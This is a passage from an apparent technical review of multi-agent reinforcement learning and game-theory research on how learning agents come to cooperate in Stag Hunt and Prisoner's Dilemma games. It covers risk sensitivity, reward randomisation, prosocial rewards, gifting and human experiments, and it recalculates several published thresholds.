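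In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems*, Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues (2022) had already trained agents with a similar penalty, on the variance that other agents' choices cause. They built up a population of policies, training each new one as a best response to a mixture of the earlier ones. They tested it in a grid version of the Stag Hunt, where gathering plants is safe but a stag gores any agent that meets it alone. The cautious population averaged 0.48 stag catches and 19.87 plants, while agents trained in ordinary self-play averaged 28.81 catches and 1.19 plants.

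Slumbers and colleagues then paired the cautious agents with a population trained to approximate a Nash equilibrium. The second population kept chasing the stag and was gored an average of 5.65 times, compared with 2.81 in self-play, while the cautious agents stayed safe. In self-play, the cautious agents were no safer than the cooperators.

Training agents to be cautious by penalising variance can discourage cooperation in a Stag Hunt but encourage it in Chicken, where defecting is the riskier choice. The same researchers tested a driving task in which two cars are stuck behind tractors on a two-way road. In the matrix version, which has the payoff order of Chicken, both drivers get 5 if they stay in lane and −50 if they both overtake. A driver who overtakes alone gets 20 and leaves the other with 0. The cautious agents earned more than those trained with other methods and crashed an average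 of 5.5 times in 50 test episodes, compared with 38.5 for the best of the other methods.

### What robustness to a noisy partner can hide

The Stag Hunt in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* separates an agent's attitude to risk from the risk in the payoffs. With R = 4, T = P = 2 and S = 0, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant in a single interaction. The method gives each agent an aversion to risk, τ, and makes it weigh bad outcomes more heavily as τ rises. Leaving aside the randomness that the method also adds to choices, its formula means that an agent should hunt stag only if

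q ≥ 1/(1 + e^(−2τ)).

A risk-neutral agent has τ = 0 and a threshold of 0.5. At τ = 1 the threshold is 0.88, about what a risk-neutral agent would face in the earlier game with S = −6. Making an agent more averse to risk thus does much the same to its cooperation as making the game riskier. (The experiments label their settings the other way round, with higher τ meaning less aversion.)

This explains why the less cautious agents earned more in self-play, but it doesn't fully explain the gap between team returns near 60 and near 20. A pair earns 8 from a joint stag hunt and 4 from a joint hare hunt, so these returns correspond to about 7.5 and 5 interactions per episode, which means the cautious agents also interacted less often. Hares are close to the starting points and stags are in the corners, so if hare is the safer choice in this game, it is because of the walking distance rather than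 the payoff matrix.

The experimenters perturbed the partner by making it repeat a fixed action, such as moving in one direction, with some probability at each step. They reported the share of its undisturbed return that each agent kept, which makes the hare hunters look better because their undisturbed returns were so low. A pair whose return falls from 60 to 30 keeps only half of it but still earns more than a pair that stays at 20. The Stag Hunt results also come from only one training run per setting.

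The same experimenters obtained a more encouraging result in *Overcooked*, where two agents prepare soup in a small kitchen and both receive the reward for each delivery. When the partner repeated a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their return, while risk-neutral agents kept less than 40%. In self-play, caution reduced return only slightly. Caution improved robustness without ending cooperation, probably because neither agent could earn a safe reward on its own instead of making soup. The result is therefore evidence about unreliable partners in a shared-reward task, but it doesn't show how agents respond when cooperating alone leads to a larger loss.

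### Reacting less to an unpredictable partner

The remedy in *The Price of Paranoia* is to leave the rewards alone and change how strongly the agent reacts to them. The agent keeps a running estimate, p̂, of how often its partner cooperates. Each time it hunts stag, it multiplies its policy update by a trust factor:

trust factor = 1 / (1 + β p̂(1 − p̂)).

The product p̂(1 − p̂) is largest when the partner seems equally likely to hunt stag or hare, so the agent reacts least to the outcomes of hunting stag when the partner is hardest to predict. Updates after hunting hare stay at full strength. With β = 1, the factor is 0.86 when p̂ = 0.8 and can never fall below 0.8.

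The factor weakens good news as well as bad, so it is not obvious why it should favour cooperation. The reason is that the agent judges each reward against a baseline, the average of its recent rewards. After a long period of cooperation the baseline is high. If the partner then becomes less reliable, both stag and hare can pay less than the baseline, and learning discourages both. Damping only the updates for stag discourages it less. Solving the condition that Ganguly and colleagues set out gives, for small β,

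change in threshold = −β (b − P) p*(1 − p*) / (R − S),

where b is the baseline. They leave out the factor (b − P), which amounts to assuming that the agent has recently earned exactly 1 more than the safe payoff. If it has earned only P, the trust factor gives no protection. Since the baseline follows recent rewards, protection also fades the longer a bad spell lasts.

The protection is weakest in the riskiest games. In the worked example, with β = 1 and a baseline of 2, the threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.70 when S = −2, but only from 0.917 to 0.910 when S = −10, which would help with very few partners.

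Ganguly and colleagues apply their version of the formula to three games, again with β = 1. Recalculating the new thresholds shows errors in two of them.

| Their name for the game | R, S, safe payoff | Original threshold | New threshold as printed | New threshold by their formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 5, −5, 2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Chicken | 4, −1, 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Pure coordination | 3, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

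Both errors make the method look better. Despite their names, the three games are one Stag Hunt at three risk levels, because each pays a fixed amount for the safe action, with R above that amount and S below it. In the game labelled Chicken, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 2 instead of 4, so exploiting the partner gains nothing. The experiments cover only the game labelled Stag Hunt, so the prediction that the method works across risk levels remains untested.

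### What the Stag Hunt experiments found

Ganguly and colleagues added the trust factor to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. They trained agents for 3,000 episodes with a partner whose strategy they drew at random at every step. Plain PPO settled on an unstable mixture, hunting stag about 63% of the time. With β = 1, which damps the updates, the agent cooperated steadily, but with β = −1, which amplifies them, it ended up hunting hare. In further runs with noise added to the partner's strategy, plain PPO hunted stag about 75% of the time, compared with over 92% for β = 1 and about 10% for β = −1.

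The partner in these runs doesn't learn, so they cannot show the process the theory describes, in which two learners make each other less cooperative. It is also unclear whether steady cooperation was the right response. If the weights for the partner's two actions are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the partner hunts stag half the time on average. Against such a partner in the Stag Hunt from the table, an agent would average 0 from stag and 2 from hare. Hunting stag would still raise the pair's combined payoff from 0.5 to 3.5, because the partner would hunt alone less often. The reported scores are ratios of combined payoffs, so an agent could score higher by cooperating at its own expense. Ganguly and colleagues may have run a safer game than the one in the table, since plain PPO would otherwise have had little incentive to prefer stag.

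A second set of runs, which compares several attitudes to risk as the partner's noise rises from 0% to 40%, is hard to reconcile with the first. At 40% noise, the agents labelled risk-averse (β = 1 and 2) cooperated only about half the time, while the risk-neutral agent and the one labelled risk-seeking (β = −1) stayed above 90%. The main experiment reverses these labels, so β = 1 is "risk-seeking" and does best, while β = −1 is "risk-averse" and collapses.

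One possible explanation is that β penalises variable rewards in the second set but damps updates in the first. If so, the second set would support the claim Ganguly and colleagues draw from it, that caution about rewards harms cooperation. But the second set would still be evidence against their account of collapse, because the risk-neutral learner kept cooperating at the highest noise level.

### Learning from the best case

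Other methods reverse the cautious approach and give extra weight to good outcomes. Like the trust factor, they change how an agent learns, while gifting, prosocial rewards and reward randomisation change the rewards or the game itself. Older optimistic methods, such as hysteretic Q-learning, adjust less after a bad surprise than after a good one. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) derive optimism from a formal measure of risk. For each of its actions, an agent averages e^(β × value) over what its partners might do, and prefers the action with the highest average. Here a larger β means more optimism. The exponential makes a good outcome count for much more than an equally large bad one.

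Their theory covers only tasks in which all agents receive identical rewards, so suppose the players in the worked example split their rewards evenly. A mismatch then pays each of them −0.5 when S = −2 and −4.5 when S = −10. The corresponding thresholds are 0.375 and 0.46 with ordinary averaging, and 0.24 and 0.27 with optimistic averaging at β = 1. Optimism lowers the threshold and makes it much less sensitive to the penalty for a mismatch. Zhang and colleagues report that their method coordinated more reliably on cooperative benchmarks than risk-neutral learning and earlier optimistic methods.

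In the original game with S = −10, where agents receive separate rewards, the same rule makes an agent hunt stag with any partner who cooperates more than about 37% of the time, although the true threshold is 91.7%. With a partner who cooperates half the time, the agent would average −4 from hunting stag, compared with 1 from hunting hare. If the partner is also learning, the agent's persistence may eventually lead the partner to hunt stag, but a partner with a fixed policy will keep leaving the agent to hunt alone.

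Ganguly and colleagues criticise optimistic methods differently, arguing that they find cooperation easily but lose it when the partner's behaviour becomes noisy. The only baseline in their main experiment was plain PPO, so it didn't test such methods. The calculation above suggests the opposite weakness, that optimistic agents may keep cooperating for too long.

### When a whole group faces the risk

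In a collective-risk dilemma, each member of a group decides whether to give up part of an endowment to help prevent a shared disaster. If enough members contribute, everyone keeps what remains. If too few do, each member loses much of the remainder with probability r. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (Merhej, Melo and colleagues, 2022) studied groups of six that needed at least three contributors. Contributing cost 10% of the endowment, and a disaster destroyed 70% of what was left.

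"Risk" here means the probability r. Raising it encourages cooperation because it hurts everyone in a group that fails, including those who contributed nothing, so defecting is no longer safe. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, lowering S hurts only the player who cooperates alone. Two players who both had to contribute for their group to succeed would be playing a Stag Hunt. With the logarithmic payoffs that Merhej and colleagues use, its threshold would be 0.0875/r, which falls from 0.875 at r = 0.1 to 0.175 at r = 0.5.

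In a group of six, a contribution changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other five contribute. Contributing is worthwhile only if the probability of that exceeds the same 0.0875/r. If the others each contribute independently with the same probability, the chance that exactly two do so never exceeds about 0.35, so contributing cannot be worthwhile unless r is above roughly 0.25. At r = 0.5, it is worthwhile when each of the others contributes with a probability between about 0.18 and 0.66. Below that range, the group will probably fail even with the extra contribution, and above it, the group will probably succeed without it. Confidence that others will contribute can therefore give an agent a reason to free-ride, whereas in a Stag Hunt it supports cooperation.

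Merhej and colleagues trained populations of 200 agents, drawing groups of six at random. Each agent used a simple rule that strengthened an action according to the reward it brought and gradually gave older rewards less weight. Cooperation and the share of groups that reached the target both rose with the risk r. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of language-model agents in this dilemma, cites earlier research in which human groups also mostly reached the target when the risk was high.

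At every risk level tested, an agent could have gained by defecting while all the others kept their policies, so the learned policies were not equilibria. Merhej and colleagues suggest that learning in a large population helped the agents avoid universal defection. When many agents defect more at once, more groups fail, and defection stops looking profitable to any of them.

They also gave half the population a higher risk than the other half. With an average risk of 0.5, widening the gap reduced the share of groups that reached the target. High-risk agents contributed more, but not enough to offset the drop among low-risk agents. The share fell most when half the agents faced no risk, though the calculation above suggests that low-risk agents already lose the incentive to contribute once their own r drops below about 0.25. At higher average risks, setting the two risks 0.1 above and below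 the average made little difference.

These populations each learned at one fixed risk level, so the results show how r affects learning, but not whether a policy learned at r = 0.9 would persist if r fell to 0.3. An agent that cannot observe r would have to infer the change from its rewards. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) models a more flexible strategy, in an evolutionary setting without reinforcement learning. The risk varies from round to round, and adaptive agents give up some payoff to learn its current level, then contribute only if the risk reaches their own tolerance threshold.

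## Training first in safer or altered games

In the previous section's Stag Hunt, two agents that each cooperate 80% of the time learn to defect at S = −10 but to cooperate more at S = −2. If they first train at S = −2 until each cooperates 98% of the time, cooperating is still the better choice when S falls to −10. The methods in this section mostly rely on this idea. They temporarily make cooperation easier to learn, so that the agents enter the original game inside its cooperative basin of attraction.

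Testing transfer requires returning the agents to the original game after they have learned in a safer or altered one. In several well-known experiments, the changes stay in place throughout, so the results show only that those changes made cooperation easier to learn.

### How rarely policy gradient finds the stag

*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, by Tang, Yu and colleagues, gives the difficulty a precise form. Each agent in their model has one number, its probability of hunting stag. Policy gradient, the basic policy-based method, adjusts this number in small steps. The starting values are random, uniform between 0 and 1. Let ε = (R − T)/(P − S), which is small when cooperating alone is costly. If ε is between 0 and 1, the probability that the pair ends up hunting stag is at most

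(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²).

An agent hunts more often after an update only if its partner's probability of hunting is above the cooperation threshold, which here equals 1/(1 + ε). If both agents start below the threshold, both drift towards playing hare. The bound is therefore the probability that at least one agent starts above the threshold.

That formula gives too high a figure, because many pairs with only one agent above the threshold also end up hunting hare. With exact gradients and equal step sizes, both agents end up hunting stag only if their starting probabilities of doing so add up to more than 2p*. When p* is at least 1/2, the share of pairs that meet this condition is 2(1 − p*)². The table applies both formulas to the games that Tang and colleagues tested, which have R = 4, T = 3 and P = 1.

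| S | Cooperation threshold | Upper bound from the theorem | Chance with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 26.5% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| −50 | 0.981 | 3.8% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.990 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Tang and colleagues ran PPO ten times on each game. It rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as S fell. Ten runs are too few to estimate such small probabilities, but the trend agrees with the theory. At S = −50, the exact-gradient success probability implies about 1,350 attempts per success, so restarting from new random policies is a poor remedy.

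### Reward randomisation

Their alternative is to restart with different payoffs.

1. Draw several altered versions of the game at random. In larger games, the reward is a weighted sum of events, such as eating an apple or catching a monster, and the method draws new weights for the same events.
2. Train a separate pair of agents in each altered game.
3. Let every pair play the original game without further training, and select the pair that earns most.
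4. If necessary, fine-tune that pair in the original game. The part of the network that predicts future reward adjusts to the restored payoffs first, while the policy stays fixed.

A second theorem covers the Stag Hunt when R, S, T and P are drawn independently between −1 and 1. With N altered games, the chance that at least one pair learns to hunt stag is at least 1 − 0.6^N, however low S is in the original game. For ten altered games, that chance is at least 99.4%.

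The 0.6 chance of failure per draw is slightly too low. The proof counts a draw as a success whenever both agents begin by hunting stag more often, which includes games like Chicken, where one agent ends up hunting stag and the other hare. In a quarter of draws, stag is the better action whatever the partner does. Another quarter are coordination games, which by symmetry end at stag half the time. The chance of success per draw is therefore 37.5% instead of 40%, and at least one of ten draws still succeeds 99% of the time.

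The most direct test of transfer uses a ten-round Stag Hunt with S = −50, in which each agent sees what both did in the previous round. Pairs trained on the original payoffs hunted hare and earned a combined 20. Other pairs trained with R = 4 and the other three payoffs at 0, so hunting stag alone carried no penalty. Without further training, these pairs averaged a combined 74.76 out of a possible 80 in the original game, which shows transfer from a threshold of 0 to one of 0.98.

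The missing 5.24 points are a measure of how secure that cooperation was. A mismatch earns the pair 55 points less than a joint hunt, so if mismatches explain the whole shortfall, they occurred in about one round in a hundred. In that case, each agent hunted hare about 0.5% of the time. At S = −50, cooperating is worthwhile as long as the partner defects in less than 1.9% of rounds, so these pairs started inside the cooperative basin. At S = −300, the limit would be 0.33%, and the same pairs would start outside the basin.

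Some altered games do not help, so the method needs its selection step. Pairs trained with T = S = 4 and R = P = 0, for example, learned to choose opposite actions and scored −470 in the original game.

### Whether cooperation survives fine-tuning

In *Monster-Hunt*, two agents share a small grid with two apples and a monster that chases the nearer agent. An apple is worth 2, catching the monster together earns each agent 5, and an agent that meets it alone loses 2. Reward randomisation found a better strategy than ordinary policy gradient, shared rewards and several exploration methods did. It also beat a control that trained the same number of pairs on the original payoffs, so the extra attempts alone don't explain its success.

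One useful alteration made apples worthless and gave a reward of 2 for meeting the monster alone. Some pairs of agents trained this way chased the monster together, which was the best strategy found, while others waited for it in a corner. After fine-tuning, the selected pairs always reached the best strategy.

*Escalation* rewards two agents for each step they take together along a lit path. If one leaves, the other receives a penalty that grows with the distance they have walked. Agents trained without the penalty already played the original game as well as possible, so Tang and colleagues didn't fine-tune them.

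An experiment in a simplified version of the online game *Agar.io* comes closer to testing whether agents keep cooperating after their rewards change. Two large cells catch small scripted cells more easily by surrounding them, but the larger partner can swallow the smaller one. The best candidates in the standard setting had trained with shared rewards. After another 17 million steps of training on individual rewards, their average number of joint catches fell only from 2.20 to 2.03, and their reward rose from 3.84 to 4.34. Pairs trained on individual rewards from the start averaged 0.48 joint catches and a reward of 1.08.

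In a harsher setting with no penalty for losing mass, joint catches rose from 1.60 to 2.04 during fine-tuning. In both settings, cooperation persisted after the altered rewards ended, even as the agents kept learning. With three runs per setting and no tests of much longer training, it is hard to say how general this result is.

Tang and colleagues also tried replacing the separate pairs with a single policy that received the payoff weights as an input and trained on new weights in every episode. Training was unstable, and the policy behaved almost the same whatever the weights. They suggest that it concentrated on the weights that made high rewards easiest to get.

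Training one agent against the varied partners from the altered games worked better, though not as well as Tang and colleagues claim. In the ten-round Stag Hunt, this agent hunted stag 9.3 times with a partner that always hunted stag and 7.3 times with a tit-for-tat partner. But it hunted stag 3.6 times on average with a partner that always hunted hare. At S = −50, the agent would lose 180 points on those lone hunts, whereas it would earn 10 by hunting hare in every round.

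### Caring about the partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer leave the game alone and change what an agent tries to maximise. An agent with prosociality α learns from

(1 − α) × its own reward + α × its partner's reward.

A selfish agent has α = 0, and one that weighs both rewards equally has α = 0.5. The cooperation threshold becomes

p*(α) = [(P − S) − α(T − S)] / (R − T + P − S).

T is greater than S in every Stag Hunt, so the threshold falls as α rises. This is the core of their theorem that the cooperative basin grows with either player's prosociality. Mutual hunting stays an equilibrium throughout because it gives both players their highest reward. Once α reaches (P − S)/(T − S), the agent's threshold is zero and it has reason to hunt whatever it expects of its partner. A selfish partner that is learning will then find that hunting gives it more reward too, so changing one agent can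 be enough to get both to hunt.

With R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = −5, equal weighting (α = 0.5) gives a threshold of 2/7, the same as pooled rewards, and α = 0.75 reduces it to zero. At α = 0.5, the threshold is below 1/2 whenever R > P, which is true in every Stag Hunt, however low S is. Peysakhovich and Lerer avoid values of α above 0.5 in their experiments because a nearly selfless agent may accept losses that exceed its partner's gains.

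In a two-player matrix game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. Prosocial agents had less effect in larger groups. When five agents played on a star-shaped network, making the central one prosocial greatly improved the chance that all five would hunt, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when everyone played everyone else. In a game where the group's success depended on whoever made the least effort, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

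The same researchers then trained neural networks on three grid games and a modified version of the video game *Pong*. Prosocial rewards generally led to higher-scoring outcomes, but the effect was weak in the grid Stag Hunt and in a harvesting game at extreme risk. The harvesting game gives 1 point to an agent that picks a young plant and 2 points to both agents if either waits for the plant to ripen. Agents acting at random often pick ripe plants, so the benefit of waiting is easy to discover, and one prosocial agent was enough to help.

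In the grid Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearer agent. Early in training, an agent usually meets the stag alone and is penalized, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid it. In a version where the stag ran away instead, agents almost never caught it together by chance and never learned to hunt. A lower threshold does not help agents that never experience the reward for cooperating.

These agents stayed prosocial throughout, so the experiments show that prosocial rewards make cooperation easier to learn, but not that it transfers. Hunting could survive a switch to selfish rewards, but only if partners defected much less often. With R = 2, T = P = 1 and S = −10, hunting is at least as good as defecting if the partner defects in up to 54% of rounds when agents weight both players' rewards equally, but only up to 8.3% when rewards are selfish. If agents defect in 10% of rounds while exploring,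 hunting would therefore be stable only before the switch. The *Agar.io* pairs kept cooperating after a switch of this kind, from shared to individual rewards.

### Gifts between learners

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, by Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, keeps the original payoffs and the selfish agents. Each agent can hunt or forage, and with either action it can also give its partner 10 points of its own reward. A gift always lowers the giver's own reward, so no equilibrium of the one-shot game includes one, and the two original equilibria remain.

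Wang and colleagues argue that gifts encourage cooperation by reducing the partner's risk. At S = −6, a lone hunter that receives a gift ends the round with 4 instead of −6. But the agents choose simultaneously, so the partner would have given it the same 10 points if it had foraged. Gifts therefore don't change the difference in average reward between hunting and foraging, so the threshold stays the same.

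The benefit has to come from the way agents learn. In the policy-gradient model that Wang and colleagues analyse, an agent that gives often has a low average reward, so both actions without a gift earn more than that average. Learning strengthens both, in proportion to how often the agent already takes them. While the agent is still giving, this adds to any leaning it already has towards hunting.

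In the main experiments, each agent was a deep Q-network, the neural-network form of Q-learning. The table gives the share of 1,024 runs that ended in mutual hunting.

| Risk level | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Low (S = −2) | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium (S = −6) | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| High (S = −10) | 0.0% | 19.0% |

With gifts, the success rate hardly depended on risk, but about four runs in five still failed. The small drop at low risk may be due to chance or to having four actions to explore instead of two. In further tests, the useful size of a gift grew with the risk. In fully connected groups at medium risk, gifts raised the success rate from 7.8% to 12.1% with three players and from 5.1% to 7.4% with four.

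Cooperation can continue after agents stop giving gifts. In one run, the agents gave gifts often at first, then less and less, and ended up hunting together without them. This is only an illustration, because Wang and colleagues chose a run that reached mutual hunting, and the agents could still give gifts at any time.

Removing the gift option from a trained pair should make little difference in the one-shot game. By the end of training, only 1% of actions are random, so each agent forages in about 0.5% of rounds. If the pair returned to the initial 30% exploration rate, each would forage in about 15% of rounds, too often for hunting to remain worthwhile at medium or high risk. The effect is harder to predict in repeated games, where agents could learn to hunt only while they receive gifts. Such cooperation would fail once gifts became impossible.

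### Borrowing a convention from an altered game

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) studied an agent that trains in simulation and then joins a group with settled habits. In their grid Stag Hunt, a plant is worth 1, catching the stag together earns each agent 5, and reaching it alone earns nothing. Ordinary self-play did not produce joint hunting in any run. To create partners that hunt, they trained agents in an altered game with no safe alternative to hunting. Plants in that game were worthless, and reaching the stag alone earned 0.1.

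The learner itself trained on the original payoffs. It played with copies of itself, but each update also made it more likely to take the actions it had seen the hunters take in the same situations. With a moderate number of observations, it often learned to hunt, and it earned almost as much with the hunters as they earned with each other. Those observations were too few for it to learn a good policy by imitation alone, but they steered it towards the hunters' convention, and it learned the rest of the policy through self-play.

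Lerer and Peysakhovich support this with a theorem about simple learners that repeatedly best-respond to each other. The theorem shows that starting from a policy that matches the observations enlarges the observed equilibrium's basin of attraction, as long as each agent has more reason to follow a convention when the other follows it more closely. A permanent imitation term could in theory create new equilibria, so they recommend phasing it out, although a constant weight caused no problems in their experiments.

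The hunters trained with altered payoffs and then played with the original ones, while the learner trained in self-play and then joined unfamiliar partners. Both transferred trained policies, but no agent kept learning after they met. An agent that hunted alone also lost only time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the convention would hold under a heavy penalty. The method also depends on the group's habits, since observing agents that gather plants would push the learner towards gathering plants.

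### Equilibrium selection since 2025

Several recent papers change the learners instead of the game. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) let each agent estimate how its current policy will affect its partner's next few updates. The agent then adjusts its own update to steer the partner's learning to its own benefit. In a Stag Hunt started from 441 evenly spaced pairs of policies, ordinary policy gradient reached mutual stag hunting from 27.0% of them, and the adjusted method from 42.6%.

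A permanent adjustment would pull the agents slightly away from the equilibrium of the original game, so Shcherbinin and colleagues phase it out. They prove that ordinary policy gradient then converges to mutual hunting if the pair is already inside a region around that equilibrium and stays there. In their experiment, 42.5% of runs cooperated when the adjustment faded and 41.25% when it stayed on. This is good evidence that cooperation can persist after the adjustment that produced it is gone, although the payoffs never changed. The proof covers training of any length but requires the learning rate to keep shrinking, so it gives no guarantee for agents that fine-tune at a constant rate.

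*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves a related result for large populations. If agents are sufficiently risk-seeking, only the payoff-dominant equilibrium persists in the long run when random deviations are rare. Sufficiently risk-averse agents settle on the equilibrium that best protects them against the worst case. The agents' attitude to risk is fixed, so the result shows which equilibrium learning selects but doesn't cover what would happen if that attitude later changed back.

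Payoff shaping is still in use. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) gives agents a bonus based only on total demand and prices, which everyone can observe. Agents reached the socially best equilibrium more often with the bonus than without it. This again shows that shaping makes cooperation easier to learn, but it doesn't show whether cooperation lasts after the bonus is removed.

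A curriculum can also backfire. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four language models play two short Prisoner's Dilemmas and a three-round public goods game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a common pot. The final test was a ten-round public goods game in which players could also pay to punish each other. After each stage, another model wrote strategic lessons that were added to the agents' prompts, while the agents' weights stayed fixed.

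Agents that went through the whole sequence earned 153.6 on average, 27.4% less than the 211.7 earned by agents that played only the final game. Many reasoned that betrayal was inevitable because it had been the rule in the earlier games. When Madmoun and Lahlou replaced the lessons with bland advice but kept the same games, earnings rose to 251.1. They attribute the lower earnings to the lessons rather than the sequence of games. But the recorded cooperation rate was 0% with both kinds of lesson, so the higher earnings are not clear evidence of more cooperation. They didn't test the opposite order, starting with coordination games, which would be closer to the idea behind reward randomisation.

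### Unaltered partners and games that reward defection

Most of these methods work best when the designer controls every learner. A prosocial agent can lead a selfish partner to hunt only if that partner keeps learning, and Peysakhovich and Lerer advise making the agent selfish when its partner doesn't adapt enough.

*Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) examines how many members of a population a designer must make more risk-seeking. In the long run, the population settles on the payoff-dominant equilibrium if the share of altered agents and the size of the change are both large enough. With a fixed change per agent, increasing the share can first polarise the population and then, at higher shares, lead it to coordinate on that equilibrium. In large populations, altering existing agents takes fewer interventions than adding new risk-seeking ones.

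The Prisoner's Dilemma is a harder case. Reward randomisation can still produce a cooperative pair, and the selection step may well choose it, but fine-tuning on the original payoffs then rewards each agent for defecting. Changing one agent's rewards can also let its opponent exploit it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a change to one player's payoffs that moved the equilibrium to an outcome where that player cooperates and its opponent defects.

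Sharing rewards removes the dilemma, and the split need not be even. In a matrix game with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, a weight of one quarter on the partner's reward makes cooperating at least as good as defecting. If the weight later drops below that, defecting becomes the better choice again, even for two agents that have always cooperated. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) develops a comparable threshold for games that take many steps. Guo and colleagues estimated the smallest exchange of rewards that achieves at least 95% of the best return in each of their environments, and it was above zero in every one.

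## From coordination games to games that reward defection

Training in a safer Stag Hunt can prepare agents for a riskier one because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of both games. Mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium of a single round once defecting on a cooperator earns more than cooperating. In *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, Duffy and Fehr (2017) studied this change in people, using games that all have R = 20, S = 0 and P = 10 and differ only in T, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator.

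The cooperation threshold in this family is 10/(30 − T). It rises from 0.5 at T = 10 to 0.67 at T = 15, so a higher temptation at first acts like a higher risk level. Lowering S from 0 to −10 at T = 10 would raise the threshold by the same amount. At T = 20 the threshold reaches 1, which lowering S alone cannot achieve. Above T = 20 the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and no belief about the partner justifies cooperating in a single round. At T = 25, defecting yields 5 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 10 more against a defector.

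Two agents that consistently cooperate can keep cooperating after S falls, until exploration or a new partner disrupts the pattern. If T rises above 20, each agent earns more the first time it happens to defect, and further training makes defection more likely.

### What repetition adds

Repeated play can restore a reason to cooperate, because defecting now may cost the agent its partner's cooperation later. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, cooperating until the agent defects and then defecting forever. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. If the game continues after each round with a fixed probability, that probability can serve as δ.

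Cooperating throughout earns R/(1 − δ). Defecting earns T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The minimum is 1/3 at T = 25 and 1/2 at T = 30. This assumes that the agent knows its partner plays grim trigger. Suppose instead that the partner does so with probability q and otherwise always defects. If the agent has the same two strategies to choose from, grim trigger is the better choice when q is at least

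(P − S) / (R − T + P − S + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)).

This is the one-round threshold with an extra term in the denominator for the value of future cooperation. When δ exceeds the minimum, the choice between the two strategies is a Stag Hunt, even if each round is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table uses δ = 5/6, the continuation probability in Duffy and Fehr's experiment.

| T | Single round | Threshold in a single round | Minimum discount factor | Threshold when repeated with one partner |
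|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stag Hunt | 0.50 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 15 | Stag Hunt | 0.67 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 25 | Prisoner's Dilemma | none | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 30 | Prisoner's Dilemma | none | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If the agent keeps the same partner throughout, raising T from 15 to 30 barely changes how likely that partner must be to play grim trigger for cooperation to be the agent's better choice. But cooperation is now better only if the partner would stop cooperating after the agent defected, which the agent could ignore in the Stag Hunt.

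The last column also helps explain why people often defect when cooperation is possible in theory. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled experiments on repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and found that people cooperated more when cooperation could be an equilibrium. However, cooperation rates were high only when the payoffs and continuation probability made cooperating very robust to uncertainty about the other player's strategy.

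### Why cooperation needs a memory

A policy that ignores past play cannot stop cooperating in response to a partner's defection. Even if it cooperated reliably in a coordination game, a partner can therefore exploit its cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The T = 30 game shows how strongly a policy must react. Cooperating in that game costs a player 10 and gives the partner 20, whatever the partner does. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability a after the agent cooperates and with probability b after it defects. Each act of cooperation then costs the agent 10 now and brings back 20(a − b) on average in the next round, so it pays when

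δ(a − b) ≥ 1/2.

With δ = 5/6, the partner must be at least 60 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. The gap is 100 points for tit-for-tat and zero for a policy without memory. An experimenter can measure this gap in a trained agent before moving it to a game that rewards defection.

An agent that remembers past moves can cooperate conditionally, but it won't necessarily learn to. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained agents by policy gradient on a repeated game with R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1.5T. Each agent saw both players' last moves, and the game continued after each round with probability 0.95. At T = 2, a discount factor of 1/2 would be enough to sustain cooperation. Yet the agents learned to cooperate reliably only when T was so low that cooperating was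 the better action in every round.

Lerer and Peysakhovich attribute this to the larger basin of attraction of mutual defection. The calculation above suggests that the basin is larger because untrained agents hardly react to each other's moves, so cooperating lowers an agent's immediate reward and brings almost nothing in return.

### What people do when the temptation changes

Duffy and Fehr put 140 students into groups of ten. In every round, the computer paired players randomly and anonymously within their group, and a die roll ended the sequence with probability 1/6. The experimenters changed T after about 30 rounds, spread over several sequences, and changed it back after about 30 more. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in each stage.

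| Order of T | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 10 | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| 30, 10, 30 | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| 15, 25, 15 | 68% | 5% | 67% |
| 25, 15, 25 | 10% | 63% | 12% |

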